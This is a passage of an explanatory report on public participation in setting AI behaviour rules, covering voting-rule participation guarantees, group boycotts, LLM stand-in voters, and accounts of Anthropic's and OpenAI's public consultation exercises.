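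Both kinds of check reward something other than an honest opinion. An annotator who always picks the longer response will agree with herself every time, even if she reads neither response. With hidden questions, she earns the bonus by matching an answer key. This is harmless if the key covers only clear mistakes, such as a response that gets the patient's age wrong. But if the company also included the choice between a full answer and a refusal in the key, it would be paying annotators who hold the minority view to hide it.

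Unpaid users are even harder to check. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to her own question and asks which she prefers. Choosing takes almost no effort, and she knows what she wanted from the answer. But Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that she has no incentive to choose carefully, and the company can't plant test questions because she writes the prompts.

One way to estimate how often users pay attention is to generate the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model 70 per cent of the time and one user picks it only 52 per cent of the time, the method estimates that she pays attention to a tenth of her choices. The company can then discard her answers. In its simplest form, the method assumes that careful users all prefer the stronger model equally often. A user who reads closely but prefers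 the weaker model's blunter medical answers would therefore look careless, and the company would discard her carefully considered answers.

Payment and a participation guarantee can still work together. A fee can persuade the sedative user to join the panel and compensate her for the evening's reading. Once she has read the responses and formed an opinion, filling in her ballot honestly takes almost no effort, so a gain of 0.0005 is enough to make it better than leaving the ballot blank.

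## When does a whole group do better by staying out?

People who share a problem, such as patients who live far from a clinic, can decide together whether to take part. A patients' association might ask its members to boycott a consultation on how an AI model should answer medical questions. Even if each member has a reason to take part, they may all do better if everyone stays away.

### What a voting rule can promise a group

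Brandl and colleagues apply their three grades of participation to groups as well as individuals. A rule satisfies SD-group-participation, the weakest grade, if staying out never gives a group a lottery that is strictly SD-better for every member. The strong grade requires that joining is never worse for any member. The very strong grade also requires that joining benefits every member who could still gain.

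The Borda rule with random tie-breaking satisfies the weakest grade. Suppose everyone in a group strictly preferred the lottery chosen without them to the one chosen when they vote. The first lottery would have a higher average Borda score on the group's ballots, and at least as high a score on everyone else's, since the rule chose it using only those. Its total would therefore be higher, which is impossible because the rule picks a lottery with the highest total when everyone votes. Maximal lotteries satisfy the weakest grade for a similar reason. Brandl and colleagues, in their paper on welfare maximisation, prove that joining never lowers a group's total welfare, measured by pairwise comparison, so at least one member doesn't lose.

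This condition gives a group very little protection. A rule can meet it even if joining makes 49 of an association's 50 members worse off, as long as the fiftieth is no worse off.

No rule satisfies the very strong grade, because members of a group can disagree. Suppose one of two friends wants a full answer about the sedative, the other wants a refusal, and there are no other options. If their joining makes either response more likely, the friend who wanted the other one loses. If it changes nothing, at least one of them misses a possible gain.

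The strong grade is also impossible for any rule that satisfies unanimity and treats all people and all options alike. Suppose one person has voted for the full answer, so unanimity makes it certain. Three friends then join, one wanting the full answer and two wanting a refusal. The vote is now tied at two each, so each response gets a probability of one half. The friend who wanted the full answer would have been certain to get it if the three had not voted.

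Both arguments depend on disagreement within the group. If all members have the same ranking, a rule that never harms an individual newcomer can't harm the group either. If the members join one at a time, each arrival makes the lottery no worse for the person arriving, and therefore no worse for anyone who shares her ranking. Such a group never does worse by joining under the Borda rule or random serial dictatorship.

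Under the single transferable vote, a whole group can do better by staying out. Mohsin gives a condition, for five options on a line, under which everyone between one end of the line and a certain point could get a result they prefer by not voting. In 100,000 random placements of the options, about 5 per cent produced the kind of result the condition applies to, and about 19 per cent of those met it. This is one of several ways the problem can arise.

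### Two people who gain by leaving together

Random serial dictatorship, in which voters drawn in random order narrow the options to their favourites, gives individuals the strongest guarantee but fails even the weakest grade for groups. Brandl and colleagues show this with four people who each have two joint favourites:

| Person | Joint favourites | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
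| 1 | a and d | b | c |
| 2 | b and c | a | d |
| 3 | a and c | b | d |
| 4 | b and d | a | c |

If all four people vote, a and b each have a probability of one third, and c and d each have one sixth. If persons 1 and 2 stay out, two orders are possible. When person 3 goes first, she keeps a and c, and person 4 then picks a. When person 4 goes first, he keeps b and d, and person 3 then picks b. So a and b each have a probability of one half, which all four people prefer to the lottery when everyone votes.

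But the pact is hard to keep. The next table shows what person 1 gets in each case. The same table applies to person 2 with the roles swapped.

| Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 1 gets a favourite | Person 1 gets her last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Votes | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 1/2 | 0 |
| Votes | Stays out | 5/6 | 0 |
| Stays out | Votes | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Person 1 does better by voting, whatever person 2 does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking the pact but both lose if both break it. Any boycott has this weakness under a rule with the strongest individual guarantee, because a member who votes anyway always gains unless she had nothing left to gain. Organisers would need members who trust each other, or some way of checking who voted.

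The example also depends on ties, so a developer can avoid the problem by asking for strict rankings. With strict rankings, random serial dictatorship gives each option a probability equal to its share of first choices. For every member of a group to prefer the result without them, that result would have to give each member's favourite at least its share of first choices within the group. Those shares add up to one, so the result would have to match them exactly, and joining would change nothing.

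### When the developer reweights the answers

Volunteers rarely resemble the whole population, so a developer may give some people's answers more weight. Suppose rural patients make up 10 per cent of the population and the developer fixes their share of the result at 10 per cent, however many reply. If one replies, her answer gets the whole 10 per cent. If 50 reply, each answer gets 0.2 per cent. If nobody replies, the 10 per cent goes to everyone else.

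The group therefore needs at least one member to join, but most can stay out without reducing its influence. Suppose the developer uses random dictatorship, all rural patients want the full answer and everyone else wants a refusal. The first rural patient to join raises the chance of a full answer from zero to 10 per cent, and the next 49 don't change it. Fixed group weights weaken random dictatorship's guarantee from very strong SD-participation to strong SD-participation, under which joining never hurts but may not help.

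Each member may then wait for someone else to do the work. If each of the 50 values the full answer at $100 more than a refusal, the first ballot is worth $10 to each of them. Suppose an evening's reading costs each person the equivalent of $5. Each would rather join than leave the group unrepresented, but would prefer another member to do it. If they can't coordinate and all settle on the same probability of joining, each must be indifferent between joining and staying out. This requires an even chance that none of the other 49 joins. Each then joins with a probability of 1.4 per cent, and there is a 49 per cent chance that nobody does. With only two members, that chance would be 25 per cent. An association could solve the problem by appointing one person and paying her for the evening.

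A single respondent may represent the group poorly, though. If 30 per cent of rural patients prefer a refusal, there is a 30 per cent chance that one chosen at random will give the group's entire weight to that minority preference.

Fixed group weights do more damage to the Borda rule. Suppose ten people from towns and one rural patient have voted. The developer averages the scores within each group, then gives the town group 90 per cent of the weight and the rural group 10 per cent.

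| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from towns | Caveats | Full answer | Refusal |
| 4 from towns | Full answer | Caveats | Refusal |
| 1 rural patient | Full answer | Refusal | Caveats |

The full answer wins with a weighted average of 1.46 points, against 1.44 for caveats. The sedative user, who is also rural, then joins and ranks the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last. The full answer's score stays the same because both rural patients rank it first, but the score for caveats rises to 1.49, so caveats win. Her favourite loses because she joined and took half the rural group's weight from a neighbour who ranked caveats last.

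With equal weights, the Borda rule never does this to a newcomer. A developer could keep that guarantee by fixing the weight of each ballot instead, for example by counting every rural ballot three times. But the group's total weight would then depend on how many members replied, and reweighting is meant to correct that.

### When the developer can ignore the result

The participation theorems assume that the result takes effect, but a developer can usually ignore it. A group may make the result harder to ignore by taking part, since a company that has consulted patients' associations, for example, may find it embarrassing to discard what they helped produce. A group therefore has to consider how joining affects both the result and the chance that it takes effect.

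Suppose the developer adopts the result with probability q and otherwise keeps its default behaviour. Let v be the value of the result to the group and d the value of the default. The group's expected value is

qv + (1 − q)d.

The following numbers are invented. The default is worth 0.5 to the group. The result is worth 0.4 if the group joins and 0.3 if it doesn't, and joining raises q from 0.2 to 0.6.

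| Choice | Value of the result | Chance that it binds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Stay out | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.46 |

Joining improves the result for the group, as it should under a participation guarantee. But the group still does better by staying out, because it dislikes even the improved result and joining makes that result three times as likely to take effect.

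The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. The group would get 0.47 by joining if that raised q only to 0.3, and 0.48 if q stayed at 0.2. Staying out also stops making sense if the group expects the result after joining to be at least as good as the default, provided that joining never makes the result worse or less likely to bind. A boycott is therefore a reasonable response to a process whose result the group expects to be worse than the default even if it joins.

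A developer could make a binding promise in advance to adopt the result no matter who takes part. With q fixed at 1, the group gets 0.4 by joining and 0.3 by staying out, so it joins. But it would still prefer that there were no process, because the default is worth 0.5 to it.

### Groups that walked out

In February 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for facial recognition. After 16 months, all the advocates who had taken part throughout left together. In a joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), they said the companies would not agree on a single concrete case in which a company should need a person's permission. The advocates considered this position weaker than existing state law.

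This case fits the conditions for a worthwhile boycott fairly well. The advocates expected the code to be worse than the default even if they stayed. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America argued that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business (*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, 2015). The advocates also thought their presence gave the process credibility. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the signatories, said there was no "multi" in a multistakeholder process without consumer groups (quoted in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*).

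The usual objection to a boycott is that it leaves the decisions to others, and what happened next partly supports this objection. NTIA continued the process, and in June 2016 the remaining participants produced a set of recommended practices. According to a statement by eight of the advocates and organisations in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), these merely "encouraged" companies to consider issues such as whether enrolment should be voluntary. The advocates took the weak text as proof that they had been right to leave and as an argument for legislation, but their absence may also have made it weaker. Since the companies had already rejected the advocates' basic demand, staying would probably have improved the text only slightly, though nobody can know what the two sides would have written together.

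In a more recent case, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders withdrew on 2 April 2025 from the European Commission AI Office's drafting of a code of practice for the models behind chatbots. The code was meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and industry, academics and civil society were advising on it. Eunews (2025) reports that the organisation objected to industry's influence and to the lack of any concrete measure to protect access to reliable information. Its director general said that it would not play the "useful idiots". The organisation had some reason to hope for a better default, because the Commission could set common standards itself if it found the final code unsatisfactory.

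Other groups objected without leaving the debate. In a joint letter on the third draft, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), some warned that companies could withhold information from other developers about optional risks they had chosen not to assess. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS judged the final version a significant step towards transparency and fundamental rights but criticised closed-door work with industry during the drafting. Reporters Without Borders had left on its own, so its departure probably harmed the code's legitimacy less than the joint walkout in the United States harmed NTIA's.

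The cases show that groups do weigh their effect on a process's legitimacy and that organisers can carry on without them, but none of this gives a numerical value for q.

### Participation-washing and refusal

Participation can also help a developer that does not intend to change its plans. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation's claims about participation hide how little power it gives people. They point to urban planning, where cities have begun to require workshops before approving a project, and experts may hold these workshops without acting on what people say.

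In the example with invented numbers, participation-washing can lower the value of the default. Part of the default's 0.5 might come from the chance that critics later persuade the developer to change course. If the developer can answer those critics by pointing to its consultation, joining may reduce the default's value to 0.45. The value of joining then falls from 0.44 to 0.42, even though the result and q stay the same.

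Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling images or solving the puzzles websites use to check for bots, often without being paid or knowing that the answers train a model. Consultation brings people in for short projects. Participation as justice means a long-term partnership that benefits everyone involved, which they think may be difficult in a company. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares these categories with Arnstein's "ladder", an older scale that ranks processes by how much power they give citizens. Neither scale measures whether casting a ballot helps the voter. A process could guarantee that nobody loses by voting and still rank low on both scales if the developer alone picks the options.

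Critics call consultation extractive when the organisation gains useful information and the participants get little back. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) reviews warnings that this can reduce people to data points, and Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, urge organisers to ask who the main beneficiaries should be. *Going public* (2023) interviewed staff at commercial AI labs, and two of them raised similar concerns, using the term "participation washing". Two also said that companies often bring in subject experts instead of members of the public.

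Some people respond by withholding their data as well as their opinions. Queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) refused to use generative AI or removed their work from searchable platforms. *Data Leverage* (2020) treats such refusals as a way for the public to pressure technology companies. It also notes that people who stop using a service often leave their data behind and may not realise it is still in use. Similarly, a developer may still train on the earlier conversations of people who boycott its consultation.

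Refusal can matter to people even if it changes nothing about the model. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) reviews research that describes refusal as a source of new communities and shared meaning, including work by Zong and Matias on "data refusal from below". *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) treats critical refusal as a form of participation. Its example is the Feminist Data Manifest-No, which pairs 32 refusals with commitments to use data differently. The value people find in refusing works like a voter's sense of duty, and it can make refusal worthwhile even when q would otherwise favour joining.

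The argument that staying out leaves the decision to others is strongest for someone whose absence nobody would notice. If the sedative user boycotts a consultation of thousands, q doesn't change and her favourite loses a vote. An organisation whose name would appear in the developer's announcement has more bargaining power, and could offer to join if the developer agreed to publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) goes further and proposes enforceable rights for cities to audit a system, refuse it and have it revised, starting when a city commissions it. A group with such rights could join without giving up its power to object.

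### AI stand-ins for people who stay away

A developer could also fill the gap with simulated votes. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested this in *Generative AI voting* (2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026), using US national elections and a 2023 vote on public spending in Aarau, Switzerland. They gave language models a description of each voter, including age, political interests and attitudes to different kinds of project, and asked the models to fill in that voter's ballot.

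The stand-ins were often wrong about individual voters. In comparisons between pairs of options, they matched people's real choices in Aarau only 5.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 28 per cent for a survey with hypothetical choices and 84.5 per cent for US elections with two candidates. The collective results were closer, with simulated and real results agreeing about 70 per cent of the time under two proportional methods, one of them the method of equal shares.

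To study abstention, Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to identify which of 252 voters in Aarau resembled typical abstainers. They removed these people's ballots, then replaced some with simulated ones. Simulating the ballots of 94 of the 126 voters with low political engagement restored up to 50 per cent more of the agreement lost by the removal than simulating those of randomly chosen voters. The advantage was smaller for voters with low digital skills or low trust in institutions.

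One reason for caution about this result is that all 252 people had voted, so they may differ from people who really stay at home. The method of equal shares is also inherently stable. It kept 84 per cent of the winning projects even when 80 per cent of voters abstained, so a close match between collective results doesn't show that the stand-ins represented anyone well. The language models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini, are now old, and newer ones may guess better. But the guesses got much worse when the models had no information about a person's project preferences, and someone who ignores every invitation will not have filled in a survey about those preferences.

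Stand-ins also change what a person gains by joining. Suppose 1,000 others take part in a random dictatorship, half wanting the full answer and half a refusal. If the sedative user stays away, the developer simulates her vote, so the draw includes 1,001 votes either way. If the stand-in would pick the full answer with probability a, she raises the chance of that answer by (1 − a)/1,001 when she votes for it herself.

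| What happens if she stays away | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| No stand-in | 0.0005 |
| Stand-in right 84.5 per cent of the time | 0.00015 |
| Stand-in right 20 per cent of the time | 0.0008 |

The more accurately a stand-in represents a person's views, the less reason that person has to vote. The people with most to gain by voting are those whose views differ from what their age, income and politics would suggest.

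Under the Borda rule, a wrong guess about how an absent person would rank the options can make it better for that person to abstain. In the earlier five-person example, one supporter of the full answer gained an even chance of getting it by falsely ranking caveats last. If her stand-in also ranked caveats last by mistake, she would do better to abstain than to vote honestly.

If the developer uses an AI model to simulate every missing ballot, staying out has the same effect as submitting the ballot the model guesses. The voting rule must then be strongly strategyproof to guarantee that joining never hurts. Random dictatorship meets this condition, but the Borda rule doesn't.

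Stand-ins also weaken boycotts. In the example with invented numbers, suppose a developer simulates the absent group's votes and claims that everyone was represented. The claim raises the chance that the result binds from 0.2 to 0.6, and the simulated votes raise the result's value to the group from 0.3 to 0.35. Staying out is now worth 0.41 and joining 0.44, so the group joins, but it is worse off than before the simulation, when staying out was worth 0.46. Reweighting can have a similar effect if one member breaks a boycott, because the developer can then count her answer as the whole group's.

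Majumdar and colleagues argue for replacing only those non-voters who want to vote but face some barrier, not those who choose to abstain. But a developer can't tell from silence alone who faces a barrier and who is boycotting. It could put a "no stand-in" option on the invitation, but it would still need a default for people who ignore the invitation. Leaving them out is the only default that doesn't attribute to them opinions they never gave.

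## Who has joined the processes that AI developers have run?

So far, most people who have voted on AI behaviour rules did so because an organiser recruited them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs public consultations on AI, had a survey company recruit about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how the votes became a constitution and how Anthropic trained a model on it. In 2025 OpenAI recruited a similar number of people in 19 countries to rank model responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company used the rankings to revise its Model Spec.

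Anthropic has since questioned many more people, but their answers do less to determine how its models behave. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. At about the same time, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, including people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) calls this survey the first Anthropic Public Record and plans to repeat it regularly.

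| | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Claude interviews, 2025 | Anthropic Public Record, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final count | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000, in 19 countries | 80,508, in 159 countries | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over |
| Recruitment | Survey company, with quotas and a test of familiarity with AI | By OpenAI, from people who read English | Open invitation to account holders | YouGov's online panel, with quotas in each state |
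| Who was missing | People with little interest in AI, everyone outside the US | People who don't read English | People without a Claude account | People offline, everyone outside the US |
| Task | Vote on short statements | Rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Talk about hopes and fears | Fill in a questionnaire |
| Method of combining answers | Agreement across two opinion groups | Proposals from staff or a model, then internal review | Claude sorts answers into themes | Weighted percentages |
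| Use of the results | A research model, and later one principle for Claude 3 | Some changes to the Model Spec | Research, and to "help shape how we build Claude" | A baseline for tracking opinion |

The two largest exercises had no voting rule. If the sedative user had told the interviewer that Claude should explain how to taper a dose, she could not have worked out what effect her remark would have, whereas in 2023 she could have looked up the voting formula.

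The final number of participants is a poor measure of how willing people are to join. A survey company that needs 1,000 people can keep sending invitations until it has them, so the sample size mostly depends on what the client ordered. The share of invited people who accept would be more informative, but for the 2023 exercise, neither Anthropic's own account nor the main text of the paper gives that share or the participants' pay. Survey panels normally reward their members with small payments or points, so the participants were probably paid something. The paper does report that the raters who later compared the finished models were paid at least $15.50 an hour, then California's minimum wage.

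### The 2023 vote on principles

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that the organisers chose a representative sample of US adults as a manageable first step. They had also considered advertising on social media, writing newspaper articles, contacting people they knew, and starting with groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, whose members would then recruit others. The survey company, PureSpectrum, matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race.

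Two screening questions then narrowed the sample. One asked which topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the other what news they had read in the last four months. Only those who chose generative AI both times could take part. In pilots without this test, the organisers had received spam and confused statements unrelated to AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that the test would not bias the sample too much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product is a much lower bar than both reading about it and discussing it. The test would have excluded the sedative user if she had asked a chatbot one question and thought no more about it.

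The invitation asked people to vote on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and promised them a part in decisions at a leading AI lab.

Participants could agree with each statement, disagree or pass. They could add their own statements after 30 votes and finish after 40. The 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Both published accounts give an average of 34, which is closer to what the raw data imply. The paper's chart of the two opinion groups shows 1,094 people, with 708 in one group and 386 in the other. Anthropic says that it removed invalid participants, so it appears to have removed about 90 people, or 8 per cent. That figure doesn't include anyone who declined the invitation or gave up on the first page.

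Most people seem to have voted about as often as the organisers asked. But they submitted 1,127 statements, an average of more than one each, although this was optional. That is modest evidence that people who are already taking part will offer ideas without further reward. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275.

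To score each of these statements, the organisers took the share of each opinion group that agreed with it and multiplied the shares together. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, to match the 95 in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. As an earlier example showed, under this kind of rule a newcomer's votes can change the groups and cause a statement she supports to be dropped.

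The process required much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. A statement needed the agreement of just over 85 per cent of each group, or of 72.3 per cent of one if the other was unanimous. Opposition from 28 per cent of the smaller group, about a tenth of all participants, was therefore enough to exclude a statement that everyone else supported.

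This makes it easier to block a statement than to get one included. Suppose 85 per cent of the sedative user's group agree with a statement. If she disagrees, she lowers that share nearly six times as much as she would raise it by agreeing. One of the organisers' 21 example statements was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical advice. Someone who wanted the full answer about sedatives could probably have done more by opposing that statement than by proposing a rule in favour of dosing schedules.

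Most disputed statements did not make the final list. One put the common good above individual preferences and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups. The statement "AI should not give advice" failed because too few people agreed with it overall. The final list included principles that the model should be as helpful as possible and that it should discourage self-harm, and Huang and colleagues left the model to handle conflicts between principles. So the vote settled little about the sedative question, on which people want different things.

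### What the votes changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, with one using the public's principles and the other the company's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent of answers correct) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and raters found them about equally helpful.

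The public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test for stereotypes. The difference was especially large for disability, which the public's principles emphasised. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The public's model did two to three percentage points worse for every political group on a test that compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. That is consistent with how people voted, since many of the principles they chose call for impartiality. People can want a chatbot to withhold its opinion on questions about which they hold firm views, so a developer can't judge such a process by whether the model agrees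 with the participants.

Neither account includes a measurement of how closely the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A vote for such a principle could therefore have changed the constitution but had no effect on the model.

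The public's model was a research experiment, and Anthropic continued to train Claude on a constitution written mainly by the company. The research had its clearest effect on a product in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the research. Participants who had read that their rules would directly instruct "our AI chatbot" may have expected a larger effect.

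In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why (Fortune, 2026). External experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic says publishing the text lets people give useful feedback. Anyone can therefore comment, but a comment has no fixed weight, unlike a vote in the 2023 exercise.

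### How OpenAI used its participants' rankings

OpenAI asked people about particular responses instead of general principles, so they could see what they were choosing. This avoids one problem with the 2023 vote. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

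Each person reviewed at least five prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four responses to each, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to represent different views of how to answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

A second model then read the Model Spec and ranked the same four responses according to its rules. On average, people agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would agree half the time, so the result is about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The figure may also overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, which could have moved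 its rankings closer to people's own.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes:

- In the automated method, a model studied the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept the drafts that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants' rankings.
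- In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which are relevant to questions about sedatives. But no researcher could read a million people's answers so closely.

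Under the automated method, taking part could leave a person with a draft that agrees less with her own rankings. The model writes the drafts after studying the disagreements, so her rankings can change which drafts are available. If the drafts were fixed in advance, the method would give people a reason to take part. Choosing the draft that agrees best with everyone's rankings is a kind of scoring rule, in which a new participant gives the most points to the draft closest to her own rankings. With fixed drafts, adding her points couldn't lead to a draft that agrees less with her rankings.

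OpenAI's staff made the final decision. They weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI adds that proposals about the highest-priority rules are less likely to succeed. Participants therefore have least influence over the most important rules, though there may be good reasons for this.

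OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Suppose the sedative user ranked the full answer first because she lives hours from a clinic. A researcher could read this as support for giving more detail to everyone, or only to people who can't see a doctor. She might support one of these rules and oppose the other.

Like the 2023 vote, this exercise focused on views that most participants shared. OpenAI left disagreements among participants to future research and suggested that it might eventually offer several default behaviours. In 2026 OpenAI still described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in.

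### Earlier experiments with other promises

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme also gave grants to outside teams to test methods of public input, and Meta began holding Community Forums on generative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots from that year, including the one with Anthropic.

The organisers of these pilots promised different things. OpenAI's pilot asked the US public to rank the risks of language models, and the results were to "inform" its tests and criteria for releasing models. In Taiwan, the Ministry of Digital Affairs consulted people on generative AI, and the results were to directly structure a planned "Ideathon" and enter government policy over the following year. The Creative Commons Foundation, which provides free copyright licences, asked how it should respond when AI companies train on works that carry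 those licences.

A developer can keep a promise to be "informed" by a consultation just by reading the results, whatever it then decides. Taiwan's promise was easier to check. Comparing turnout across the pilots would not show whether firmer promises attract more people, because the pilots also differed in country, subject and recruitment.

### Paid, volunteering or affected

People who accept a survey company's invitation might not volunteer, and neither they nor volunteers necessarily include the people a behaviour rule affects most.

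Organisers can fill panels. YouGov reached nearly 52,000 people in about six weeks. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states but found only 232 in Alaska. Weighting can give Alaskans their proper share of the national result, but it can't add the opinions of people who didn't answer.

The best evidence that people volunteer is that 80,508 took part in interviews with Claude, far more than the 1,250 professionals on whom Anthropic says it had previously tested the interviewer. Still, the turnout is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were invited. If ten million people had accounts, for example, fewer than 1 per cent took part.

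The interviewees' reasons for taking part are also unclear. Anthropic told them that it would use their answers for research and might publish them anonymously. It says the findings help shape how it builds Claude, but it asked interviewees about their hopes and fears and did not offer them a vote on any rule. Some may have wanted to influence the company, and others may simply have enjoyed the conversation.

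Interviewing only users also leaves out many people who worry most about AI. In the Public Record survey, 54 per cent of Americans who use AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't use it at all. The gap was the same, 16 points, for the fear that people will stop thinking for themselves. Of the people Claude interviewed, 81 per cent said AI had already taken a step towards what they most wanted from it. A developer who treated their views as the public's would probably underestimate how much caution people want.

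The data provide almost no evidence that affected groups join. In 2023 the organisers decided not to recruit through groups such as Black in AI, and Huang and colleagues did not analyse the votes by demographic group, for privacy reasons. Anthropic's 2026 invitation to 15 Christian leaders to advise on Claude comes closer, but the company chose them, and they advised without a formal vote.

The outcome of a process can be misleading about who took part. Disabled people may have gained from the 2023 vote, since the public's principles asked for responses that are accessible to them, and Anthropic later added the principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. But the published analysis doesn't show how many disabled people voted, and other participants may have supported these statements out of concern for them. Such concern is encouraging, but it doesn't help a group whose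 needs other people have not thought about, such as patients coming off a sedative without a doctor.

### Does AI in the process put people off?

In the recent exercises, OpenAI used a model to look for patterns in participants' rankings and propose rules, and Anthropic used Claude to conduct interviews and sort the answers. Using models this way lets a developer consult far more people, but it may also change who agrees to take part.

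Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested whether using AI to help run a public discussion affects people's interest in joining it. They surveyed 1,850 Germans from an online panel, matched to the population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six out of 12 tasks involved in running a discussion, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions and checking facts. An AI did three of the six tasks, chosen at random, and a human did the other three. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in joining such a session.

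Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34). This is a small effect, about 0.15 standard deviations, since the standard deviation of the answers was 1.98 points. People also expected the discussion to be 0.29 points worse with an AI, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

People particularly disliked giving an AI tasks such as summarising content, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions. They minded AI fact-checking much less. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that people may be most reluctant to hand over the step that turns their answers into a decision, a step that OpenAI partly automated.

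The effect varied with how risky people thought AI was. The researchers' estimates imply that interest drops by about 0.47 points for someone whose perception of AI's risks is one standard deviation above average, and by about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. A consultation run by AI may therefore lose more of the people who think AI is dangerous. If those people also tend to want stricter behaviour rules, the resulting rules will be more permissive than the public wants, even under a voting rule that gives everyone a reason to join.

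People who say they are interested in joining may not turn up, though. Income, education and having young children made no significant difference to stated interest, which surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch. They suggest that time and money matter more when people actually have to spend them. People who were interested in politics or enjoyed thinking hard were more interested in joining, so volunteers may also differ from other people in these ways.

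The reluctance may also fade with experience. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with an AI facilitator than with a human one. Tessler's participants had used the system, whereas the Germans had only read descriptions. But most people invited to take part, like the Germans, have to decide before trying the process. The German experiment also covered only one country and asked about political discussions in general, so its effect may be larger or smaller for a consultation on chatbots.

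### Would a better voting rule or a firmer promise attract more people?

None of this evidence answers the question. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch varied who did the work, but not how the answers would determine the outcome or whether anyone would act on it. In each of their exercises, the developers offered the same process to everyone they invited. If more people had joined one exercise than another, the cause could have been the payment, the subject or the length of the task.

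A developer could test how a promise to adopt the result affects participation by randomly assigning people to two invitations. Half would be told that the company will consider their answers, and half that it will adopt the result. If 10 per cent accepted the first invitation, the developer would need to send about 3,800 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent. That is a small number for a company that can write to every account holder. Both invitations would have to be true, so the company would need to hold two consultations and adopt the result of one.

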